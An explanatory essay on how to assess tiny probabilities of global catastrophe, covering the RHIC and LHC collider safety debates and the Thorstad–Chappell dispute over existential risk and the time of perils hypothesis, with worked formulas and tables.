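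The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test at Los Alamos mispredicted its yield because their model was wrong. They understood the theory, but they left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Johnson adds that the same omission made a later bomb explode with three times its predicted yield.

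NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software produced output in Imperial units, but the software that received it expected metric units.

### The fears about RHIC

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which makes particles collide at nearly the speed of light. Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, wrote to the magazine because he worried that the collider might create a black hole. As Johnson recounts, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might make strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into the same matter, until the whole Earth had become a dense sphere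 about a hundred metres across.

Two groups of physicists examined the danger that year. Brookhaven's director commissioned a group of four, including Wilczek, and three theorists at CERN wrote a separate paper. Both groups thought that theory made the disaster extremely implausible. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years. If such collisions could start the process, it should already have destroyed the Moon or many stars.

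The groups used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. The CERN group's main bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸. The Brookhaven group's bounds ranged from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁴, depending on their assumptions, and they wrote that even the weaker ones left "a comfortable margin of error".

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to these descriptions in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). The CERN group had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But its bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. The bound was compatible with a high probability that such a run would destroy the Earth. After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring descriptions and refined its calculations, which lowered each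 bound by a factor of ten.

Kent later guessed that they had mistaken evidence against a large risk for evidence against any risk. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been about e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero, so its survival rules out a risk that large. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made only about one such strangelet. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

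### From probabilities to expected deaths

To show what the bounds allowed, Kent multiplied them by the number of people then alive:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × 6,000,000,000.

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions (revised) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
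| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions (revised) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent thinks RHIC would clearly not have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. On the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, a gamble with an expected toll of 120 is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He also compares the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which he reads as ruling out a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. This limit equals 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing it by the world's population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If future generations count too, at his rough figure of 10¹⁷ lives, the limit falls to about 10⁻²².

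The figure of 120 is the highest expected toll that the CERN group's bound allows, not an estimate of the danger. Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. He argues that if a risk as high as the bound would be unacceptable, the bound alone cannot show that the experiment is acceptable. Alvaro De Rújula, the leader of the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". But someone who rejects the multiplication still needs another way to decide whether 2 × 10⁻⁸ is low enough.

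In 2015 Kent reported that he had mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven group's weakest bound in his own paper. He thanked Johnson, whose 2009 article had used the uncorrected figures, for querying it. The correction halved the corresponding expected deaths but did not change his argument.

### The black holes of the LHC

In 1999 the Brookhaven group also wrote that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but they assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, Johnson reports, two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the LHC might make black holes, perhaps one every second. A 2003 CERN report accepted this but concluded that the black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theorists had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit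 this radiation "remains an open question", although Unruh's earlier work had supported the prediction. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can live only on a planet that has survived, so we would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. They corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² a year.

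CERN's next assessment, in 2008, relied on a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano with three layers of argument. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they did not decay, any made by cosmic rays have been harmless, so those made by the LHC would be too, unless they could shed electric charge rapidly, which present theory suggests they cannot do. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

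Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They gave no probability of disaster, but Johnson notes that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. This was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The figure therefore depends on whether astronomers judged the star correctly and physicists modelled it correctly, and the chance of a mistake in either is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

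Ord and colleagues praise the layered argument but deny that it settles the question. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires P(X|¬A)P(¬A) to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed, must be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. They conclude that the safety report "should not be the final word" and ask for further work by a group with expertise beyond physics.

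They also expected CERN to go ahead without it, and CERN did. The LHC's operation since then is evidence against a quick disaster but not a slow one. Johnson points out that in Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there were a single extra dimension. Giddings and Mangano dismiss that case because of the evidence from white dwarfs.

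### Why doubt raises very small probabilities

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, because a hidden error might have led to the risk being understated or overstated. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A), the chance if it is flawed, so it lies between them. Doubt therefore raises the reported figure if P(X|¬A) is higher than that figure and lowers it if P(X|¬A) is lower. In the next table, the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are both fixed at one in a thousand.

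| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | slightly below 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |

Almost any value of P(X|¬A) exceeds one in a billion, so doubt about the argument behind an estimate that low nearly always raises the estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the CERN group's argument and built a new one without it, which gave a lower bound than the CERN group's 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. This isn't a counterexample, because the formula concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, and the new argument may contain some.

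### What a second argument adds

The chance of a hidden flaw never reaches zero, but a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining risk. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. However, independence is hard to achieve. If both arguments rest on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, but are otherwise independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 900. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption cannot bring this probability below 1 in 1,000.

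Kent saw this difficulty in the case for RHIC's safety. Even if defenders combined the theoretical arguments with the cosmic-ray bounds, one mistaken belief about strange matter could undermine both, because the bounds also depend on theory. The same doubt applies to the three layers of the LHC argument, though the white dwarf evidence at least does not depend on black holes decaying.

Some remedies work on particular kinds of error. A second team repeating the calculations will probably catch arithmetic mistakes, and a different model can expose an omission like the lithium-7 at Castle Bravo. Neither would have helped Kelvin, since every physicist of his time lacked the same fact. Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into a team that assesses the risk and a team that tries to show that it is real. Kent had earlier called for a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical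 bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he warned that even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The result depends mostly on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC we have "very little idea" what it is. In their first example they simply assume it is one in a thousand. If they had assumed one in a billion, the total probability of catastrophe would have stayed at one in a billion. For the LHC, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw and 6.5 billion people, assuming 1% gives 6,500 expected deaths, while assuming one in a million gives 0.65.

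If a proof of safety fails, its readers are roughly where they were before they read it, so P(X|¬A) should be close to the credence that the disaster deserves on everything else they know. Kent lists five things that must all be true for a strangelet disaster: strange matter is stable, some negatively charged lumps of it last long enough to matter, RHIC can make them, they survive being slowed down in ordinary matter, and they then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. There are theoretical objections to the first three. An error in the cosmic-ray calculation would leave those objections intact, but a mistake in the theory of strange matter might weaken all of them at once. So P(X|¬A) should be higher if the theory is wrong than if the calculation is, but the paper uses one value for both.

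This also weakens one of the paper's claims about RHIC. The CERN group needed about 30 steps to reach their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which Ord and colleagues say would "easily overshadow" the bound. But 0.3% is the chance of an error, not of a catastrophe. By their formula, the error term exceeds the bound only if P(X|¬A) is above about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be that high, but the claim needs an argument to support it.

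Past mistakes are little help in estimating P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Critics found several faults in the collider safety arguments between 1999 and 2005, and none turned out to conceal a real danger. But a handful of harmless errors is too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, and if one of them had hidden a disaster, nobody would have survived to record it.

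### Pencils and dragons

Ord and colleagues argue that their method does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Where no plausible mechanism connects an act with a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses balance. They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the reported one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the probability is one in a million. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

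Defenders of the LHC made a similar complaint about absurd fears. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had relied on published theory about what this particular machine might produce. By the same reasoning, a tobacco company could say that cigarettes have a quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

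Asking for a mechanism rules out cases like pencils and dragons, but not harder ones. One blogger suggested that the LHC's liquid helium might explode like a small supernova. Physicists had observed an effect of that kind in rubidium, and two CERN theorists answered that helium is too different. The fear therefore had a mechanism of a sort, so the reason for dismissing it has to be that it deserves a very low credence. Neither the formula nor Chappell's argument supplies that credence.

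### Collider risk in court

Opponents of the LHC sued in Switzerland, Germany and Hawaii and applied to the European Court of Human Rights. By late 2009, according to Johnson, no court had ruled on whether the machine was safe. The Swiss case failed because CERN has legal immunity there, and the judge in Hawaii found that the US government's role in the project was not enough to give her jurisdiction.

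A court that reached the question might turn to a rule from a 1947 case about a barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, which is the expected loss. Judge Richard Posner made a similar calculation for RHIC in a 2004 book. He estimated the benefits of the research at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion. He then multiplied a one in a million chance of extinction over ten years by a loss of $500 trillion. The resulting expected loss of $500 million left the project with a deficit of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with figures he thought equally defensible. With benefits of $3.0 billion and a loss of $180 trillion, the deficit became a gain of $1.1 billion.

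Johnson concludes that judges cannot decide a case with such sums and should instead examine how likely the experts are to be mistaken. They should ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of reasoning is, and whether the experts have a stake in the answer. He does not want judges to distrust all science because astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, an argument that "proves too much". CERN did poorly on Johnson's tests. Its grounds for dismissing the risk from black holes had changed repeatedly within a decade, and all five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. Its chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small.

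Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC. His tests all bear on P(¬A), the chance that the safety argument is wrong. A judge would also need some evidence about how likely the disaster would be if the argument were wrong, and an expert's career interests don't provide it.

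## How much is preventing extinction worth? The dispute between Thorstad and Chappell

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about how likely it is that the risk of human extinction, if it is high now, will soon fall to almost nothing. No record can settle this question. Thorstad explained why so much depends on it in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* addressed to people who, like many longtermists, hold two views. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Existential risk pessimism is the view that this risk is very high this century, say 20%. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by that date.

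Thorstad argues that, across a wide range of assumptions, pessimism about extinction risk makes reducing that risk less valuable. Most people would expect pessimism to support the astronomical value thesis instead, because a likely threat usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. Thorstad grants the pessimists that we should use expected value and give future people full weight, so they cannot answer him by rejecting his ethics or his decision theory.

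### A constant risk every century

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it comes to 999v.

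Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The action raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century, v, and then faces the same series of risks again, which is worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the action gains

fr × v/r = fv.

The answer does not depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries. Both reductions are worth half a century, because halving a higher risk adds more to the chance of survival, but the future it saves is shorter.

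The gain cannot exceed v, even if the action removes this century's risk completely. An action that cuts the risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Comparing equal reductions in percentage points, instead of halvings, is worse for the pessimist. A pessimist might object that this comparison is fairer because halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, but removing one percentage point is worth only 0.05v when the risk is 20%, compared with 0.5v when it is 2%.

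### Growing value and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people could be living longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N, N² or N³. The table gives the value of an action that cuts this century's risk by 10%.

| Value of the Nth century | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
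| v (constant) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Nv | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N²v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| N³v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of the action at every level of risk, but far more for optimists than for pessimists. With quadratic growth, moving from a 0.2% risk to a 20% risk divides the value by about 11,000. With cubic growth, which Tarsney uses to model people spreading through space in all directions, the action is worth a substantial 60.5 centuries even to a pessimist. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen, citing demographic models in which the population shrinks. He also points out that the gain falls sharply if the expansion starts late.

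He also considers actions that cut the risk by a fraction f in every century. In the simple model, such an action is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, which is modest for such a large and lasting reduction.

### If the danger is temporary

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that a civilisation suddenly gains the power to destroy itself, then either learns to limit that power or perishes. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity. In Thorstad's version, the danger may last several centuries before the risk falls.

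In the simplest case the dangerous period ends with this century. Call the later risk s. Surviving this century is then worth v/s instead of v/r, because every century after this one carries the lower risk. The gain from the action is

fr × v/s.

The current risk, r, no longer cancels out. If r is 20% and s is 1 in 100,000, the gain is 0.2 × 100,000 × fv, or 20,000fv, compared with fv in the simple model.

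For a dangerous period of N centuries, Thorstad derives

gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second covers the safe period, and all the astronomical value comes from it. It is large only if s is very small and N is small, because humanity must still survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach the safe period. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the gain is 16v. (The draft's text gives 160 centuries, but its table and formula give that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) With fifty dangerous centuries, the gain is 0.1v, the same as if the danger never ended.

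Thorstad illustrates the importance of N with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only the weekend and she can expect a long life afterward, she should spend heavily on staying alive. If it will last a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and she would do better to make her remaining days pleasant.

So pessimism about the present can support the astronomical value thesis, up to a point. With one dangerous century, the gain rises in proportion to the risk r. With N dangerous centuries, the factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r equals 1/N, which is 20% for a five-century period. Above that level, more risk reduces the gain because humanity is more likely to die out later in the period even if the action succeeds.

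### Reasons to expect a safer future

Pessimists usually say that risk is high because people have developed technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so Thorstad thinks a pessimist needs a reason to expect the risk to fall, and he examines three possible reasons.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail and tests it on particular virtues. He calculates that if all nations acted as one, the government of a nation with 5% of the world's population would act for at most twenty times as many people as before. Its concern about extinction might then rise twentyfold, but the pessimist needs a far larger reduction in risk. Governments could also become more patient with long-term problems, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they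 are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad counts among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, society divides its labour between producing consumption goods, which raises existential risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so an ideal society shifts labour into safety. Under a range of assumptions, it does so fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the pessimists' main worries, engineered pandemics and rogue artificial intelligence, come from technology, not consumption. He adds that safety research can be dangerous, because anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. He also objects that Aschenbrenner assumes society allocates its resources optimally, when every country has an incentive to leave safety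 work to others.

The remaining argument is that a species living on many planets is hard to destroy. Settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligence or a deliberate pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. He allows that people spread over many light years might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached them, but he thinks spreading that far would take many millennia.

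In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. He says it raises too many questions to settle in a paper. He finds three other arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive, but the hypothesis is improbable only if this fourth route is improbable too.

### A 1% credence in a safe future

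Chappell objected to an earlier text in which Thorstad dismissed the time of perils hypothesis as "probably false". In the journal version, Thorstad says more cautiously that it is "not well supported", but that could still mean a probability of 1% or one in a trillion.

Suppose someone gives 99% credence to the simple model with a constant risk of 20%. She gives the other 1% to a future in which the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 100,000 in every later one. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f then has an expected gain of

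0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 20,000fv = 200.99fv,

or about 201fv. All but 0.99 of this comes from the hypothesis that she thinks is 99% likely to be false. If she had committed the best model fallacy and used only her preferred model, she would have arrived at fv. The two models contribute equally when her credence in the safe future is 1 in 20,001. To treat the hypothesis as negligible she would have to go well below that.

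The calculation assumes that every century has the same value in both models, that extinction ends all value, and that there is no limit to how long humanity might last. It also assumes that the action is equally effective in both models and affects only this century's risk, and that the safe period begins as soon as this century ends. The next table relaxes the last assumption by letting the 20% risk continue for longer.

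| Dangerous centuries | Gain if the hypothesis is true | Expected gain at 1% credence | Credence at which the two models contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000fv | 201fv | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 16,000fv | 161fv | 1 in 16,000 |
| 5 | 8,193fv | 83fv | 1 in 8,200 |
| 10 | 2,685fv | 28fv | 1 in 2,700 |
| 20 | 289fv | 3.9fv | 1 in 290 |
| 50 | 1.4fv | 1.0fv | 42% |

A 1% credence therefore has a large effect if the danger ends within a few centuries and almost none if it lasts for fifty centuries. The length of the future also matters, since the 201fv in the first row falls to about 20fv if humanity can last no more than a million years.

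Whether 201fv is astronomical depends on f. Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in Reflective Altruism, suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of careful spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If a century of human life is worth 10 billion lives and the risk is a constant 20%, survival is worth five centuries. The spending then saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, compared with $3,000 per life for the health programmes in Tarsney's comparison. On the mixed view, the credence in a safe future makes the cost about 200 times lower, or about $10 per life. But if the chance of success is a thousand times smaller, the costs are $2 million and about $10,000 per life, and the health programmes are cheaper even on the mixed view.

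### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad replied on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in December 2025, questioning the basis for the 1%. He had argued that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change this. He would expect a defender to dispute one of these claims. Instead, in what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, the defender assigns the hypothesis a modest probability, points out that the stakes are enormous, and declares the case for longtermism sound.

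Thorstad also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and cutting the risk of extinction by 1 part in 10²⁰ adds 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a one in a trillion chance of someone discovering how to double the number of minds with each fixed increase in energy would make the expected number far larger. Thorstad sees no substantial evidence for either probability.

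His first argument against the gambit is that both sides can use it. Pascal's wager recommends belief in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs the sacrifices belief requires. The traditional reply is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes only believers not named Carol. Thorstad calls this the naming game. He adds two examples, a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and a "time of Carol" in which a dictator of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. The right response is that these futures are wildly implausible, not to invent a benevolent dictator to balance Carol. This means we have to argue about how plausible each future is, however large the stakes.

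Thorstad then argues that low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the distant future. These claims are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can add up to no more than 1, and at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1% each. Since people could make countless such claims, nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He would put the probability of the time of carols below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He concludes that such a claim starts with a tiny probability, and anyone who assigns it more has to argue for it.

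The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that yield the highest values make several strong claims at once:

- existential risk this century is startlingly high, perhaps 10–20%;
- it will drop sharply within a few centuries;
- the drop will be a factor of 10,000 to 100,000;
- the risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

The argument usually also depends on optimistic assumptions about population and welfare. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the probability of all of this being true is near 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

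Both models in the mixture above share the first claim, so how demanding the conjunction is depends only on the other three. Their joint probability is 1% if each has a probability of about 22%, given that the ones before it are true. At about 3.7% each, the hypothesis contributes as much as the simple model. At 1% each, the joint probability is one in a million and the hypothesis adds only 0.02fv.

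Thorstad's last argument is that the gambit weakens the longtermist's case each time it is used. In a book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*, he follows a strategy he calls shedding zeroes. He starts from the longtermist's estimate that the best long-term projects are many orders of magnitude better than their rivals, then raises a series of objections, each meant to remove some of those orders. A longtermist who answers an objection by saying that it has at least a 1% chance of being wrong loses two zeroes each time. In the mixture, the safe future contributes 20,000fv if it is certain, 200fv after one such reply, 2fv after two and 0.02fv after three. Thorstad writes "Twice in a week? That's how you go bankrupt" of Bentham's Bulldog, who had used the gambit again three days later to defend fanaticism.

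The gambit stops working sooner for some purposes. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, they outweigh most competing duties. Their argument requires long-term projects to be much better than the alternatives, not just slightly better. The gambit is even more limited under decision rules that ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

The strategy is sound where a payoff depends on all the doubtful claims being true, because their probabilities then multiply. It is weaker where the claims are alternative routes to the same result. If wise government, settlement of space and advanced AI each had an independent 1% chance of making humanity safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 3%. Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore raise its probability by identifying additional routes to safety.

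### What Chappell and Mathers replied

Chappell commented the same day that Thorstad had misread him. He said his essay was about how expected value works and was not meant to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible. He felt he was being criticised for overlooking an argument that it is negligible, when Thorstad had argued in his paper only that the case for the hypothesis was inconclusive.

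Chappell is largely right that his essay's main argument is conditional on the credence. But he also wrote in the essay that the hypothesis "can (and should) rationally shape our expected value judgments". The "should" holds only if the credence is warranted, and the essay offers no evidence that it is. Thorstad could fairly ask for that evidence, though he was wrong to call the assignment of probabilities the essay's primary argumentative move.

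Another commenter, David T, thought the two were talking past each other, and Chappell partly agreed. Chappell had read the naming game as the claim that opposite possibilities cancel, which his essay had allowed for. David T read it as the claim that there are so many possibilities that any one of them deserves a trivial probability without strong evidence. On his reading, the objection can succeed even if the good future and a horrible one with the same stakes aren't equally likely.

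Chappell did say that the time of carols was not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and David Mathers gave four reasons for agreeing:

1. The time of carols is much more specific. Mathers compares the claim that there will be cars on Mars in 2120 with the claim that there will be a crate-stacking humanoid robot there nicknamed Carol. Risk could be high for a while and then very low in many significantly different ways.
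2. Longtermists do argue that current risk is high. Nobody argues for the time of carols.
3. People want to avoid extinction, and they want even more to avoid massive disasters in their own lifetimes. These motives may well last for millions of years, so future people can be expected to work towards safety. Few will ever want universal compulsory carols. Mathers thinks this is the most important difference.
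4. The time of carols strikes everyone as silly on first hearing and the time of perils does not. Mathers gives such reactions some weight, though he suspects that this may be the first reason again.

The first reason also exposes a gap in the argument from competing claims. The number of rivals a hypothesis has depends on how finely we divide the future. "Risk falls below 1 in 100,000 within five centuries and stays there" covers a huge number of detailed histories, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Thorstad can assign each history a minute probability without making the sum tiny. The model in which risk stays at exactly 20% forever is also a very specific claim, so by the same reasoning it should start with a trivial probability.

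None of this gives a specific probability. Mathers said he was far from sure that Thorstad was wrong to want an extremely low one, although he would probably side with Chappell if that meant below about 1 in 10,000. With one dangerous century, a credence of 1 in 10,000 in the safe future adds 2fv to the action's expected value, which is fv in the simple model. Even a credence that low therefore triples the value of the action, though it does not make the value astronomical.

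### Must later risks be implausibly low?

Before tobycrisford withdrew his objection that believers in a long future are overconfident about later centuries, Chappell replied that the risk in the 50th century could be 1 in 1,000 and could halve in each century after it. tobycrisford answered that this would put the risk in the 100th century at about 10⁻¹⁸, which again sounds overconfident.

He changed his mind after deriving what happens when the risk in century N falls only as 1/N. The chance of surviving N centuries is then also roughly proportional to 1/N, so the chance of dying out in century N is about 1/N². A future that ends in century N is worth about N times v, so it adds about v/N to the expected value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite.

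The derivation is correct, but the sum grows very slowly and is infinite only if the future never ends. If the risk in century N is 1/(N + 4), it starts at 20%, and the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). The expected value of the future is then about 58v over the next billion years (ten million centuries) and only about 86v over a trillion. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains about 15fv over the billion years, which is more than the fv of the simple model but far less than the 20,000fv the same cut gains if risk later drops suddenly to 1 in 100,000.

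The rate of decline matters too. If the risk falls about twice as slowly, as 2/(N + 9), it also starts at 20%, but the expected value is only 8v even if time is unlimited. If the risk in century N is a tenth of 1/N, the expected value over a billion years is about 2 million v. If the risk is 1/(N + 4) and the value of each century is proportional to N, it is about 40 million v over the same period. So a risk that falls as 1/N gives an enormous expected value only if the risk is also much lower, the value of each century grows, or time is unlimited.

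The original objection fails for a simpler reason. Suppose that tobycrisford's believer gives a 10% probability to the risk dropping to 1 in 100,000 after this century, and 90% to it staying at 20%. If humanity reached the 50th century, she would have strong evidence against the constant risk, because humanity would have had only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of surviving that long under it. She would then put the risk in the 50th century at about 1 in 20,000. That estimate is not absurd after 49 centuries of survival, and she could reach it even though she started out only 10% confident that the danger would pass.

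### Who has to justify the credence

Thorstad and Chappell can accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because Chappell gives the time of perils hypothesis a credence high enough to matter and Thorstad sees no reason to. Each also thinks the other has the burden of proof. Thorstad gives a strong claim about the future a trivial probability until someone argues for a higher one. Chappell replies that people start from different priors and that neither side can treat its own as the default. He calls it "just stacking the deck" to insist that an opponent accept your priors or produce an extensive argument, and he thinks whoever wants to change someone's mind has to offer the argument.

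Chappell finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible. He says Thorstad seems to assume that people could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and that Thorstad called the idea that superintelligent AI might greatly improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Chappell cannot imagine being so sure of technological limits even a few centuries ahead. He also warns that declining to assign any probability in practice means assigning zero, which may be a worse estimate than an uncertain positive one.

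For positive support he cites Carl Shulman's case, which he calls reasonably plausible, that civilisation would be stable if it survived the next few centuries. Seven months earlier, Mathers (2025) had asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether leading longtermists had replied to Thorstad, and Ryan Greenblatt had pointed to the same argument. Greenblatt added that very large future populations were not vanishingly unlikely, since some people want to create them and no group clearly wants to prevent it. This is the kind of argument Thorstad asks for, although it supports a possibility more than a particular credence.

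Thorstad explained in the December thread why his papers state no credences. He does not think he has given adequate grounds for one, and if he wrote that the hypothesis had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, referees would rightly object that his arguments did not support it. He calls the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive and leaves readers to decide how badly they fail. He believes most academic readers already consider the claims highly improbable. Mathers guessed that most would instead say they had no idea, except that the hypothesis was definitely quite unlikely.

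That modesty weakens his conclusion. A paper that gives no grounds for a credence below 1 in 20,000 has not shown that the hypothesis is negligible, at least in the version where safety begins next century. Likewise, a pessimist who gives no grounds for a credence above that figure has not shown that the hypothesis is more than negligible. Thorstad has an advantage, because both sides accept that a conjunction of strong claims is less likely than its denial. But a credence below 1 in 20,000 requires more than 99.995% confidence that the risk won't fall so far and so soon, which is also a claim about centuries that nobody has observed.

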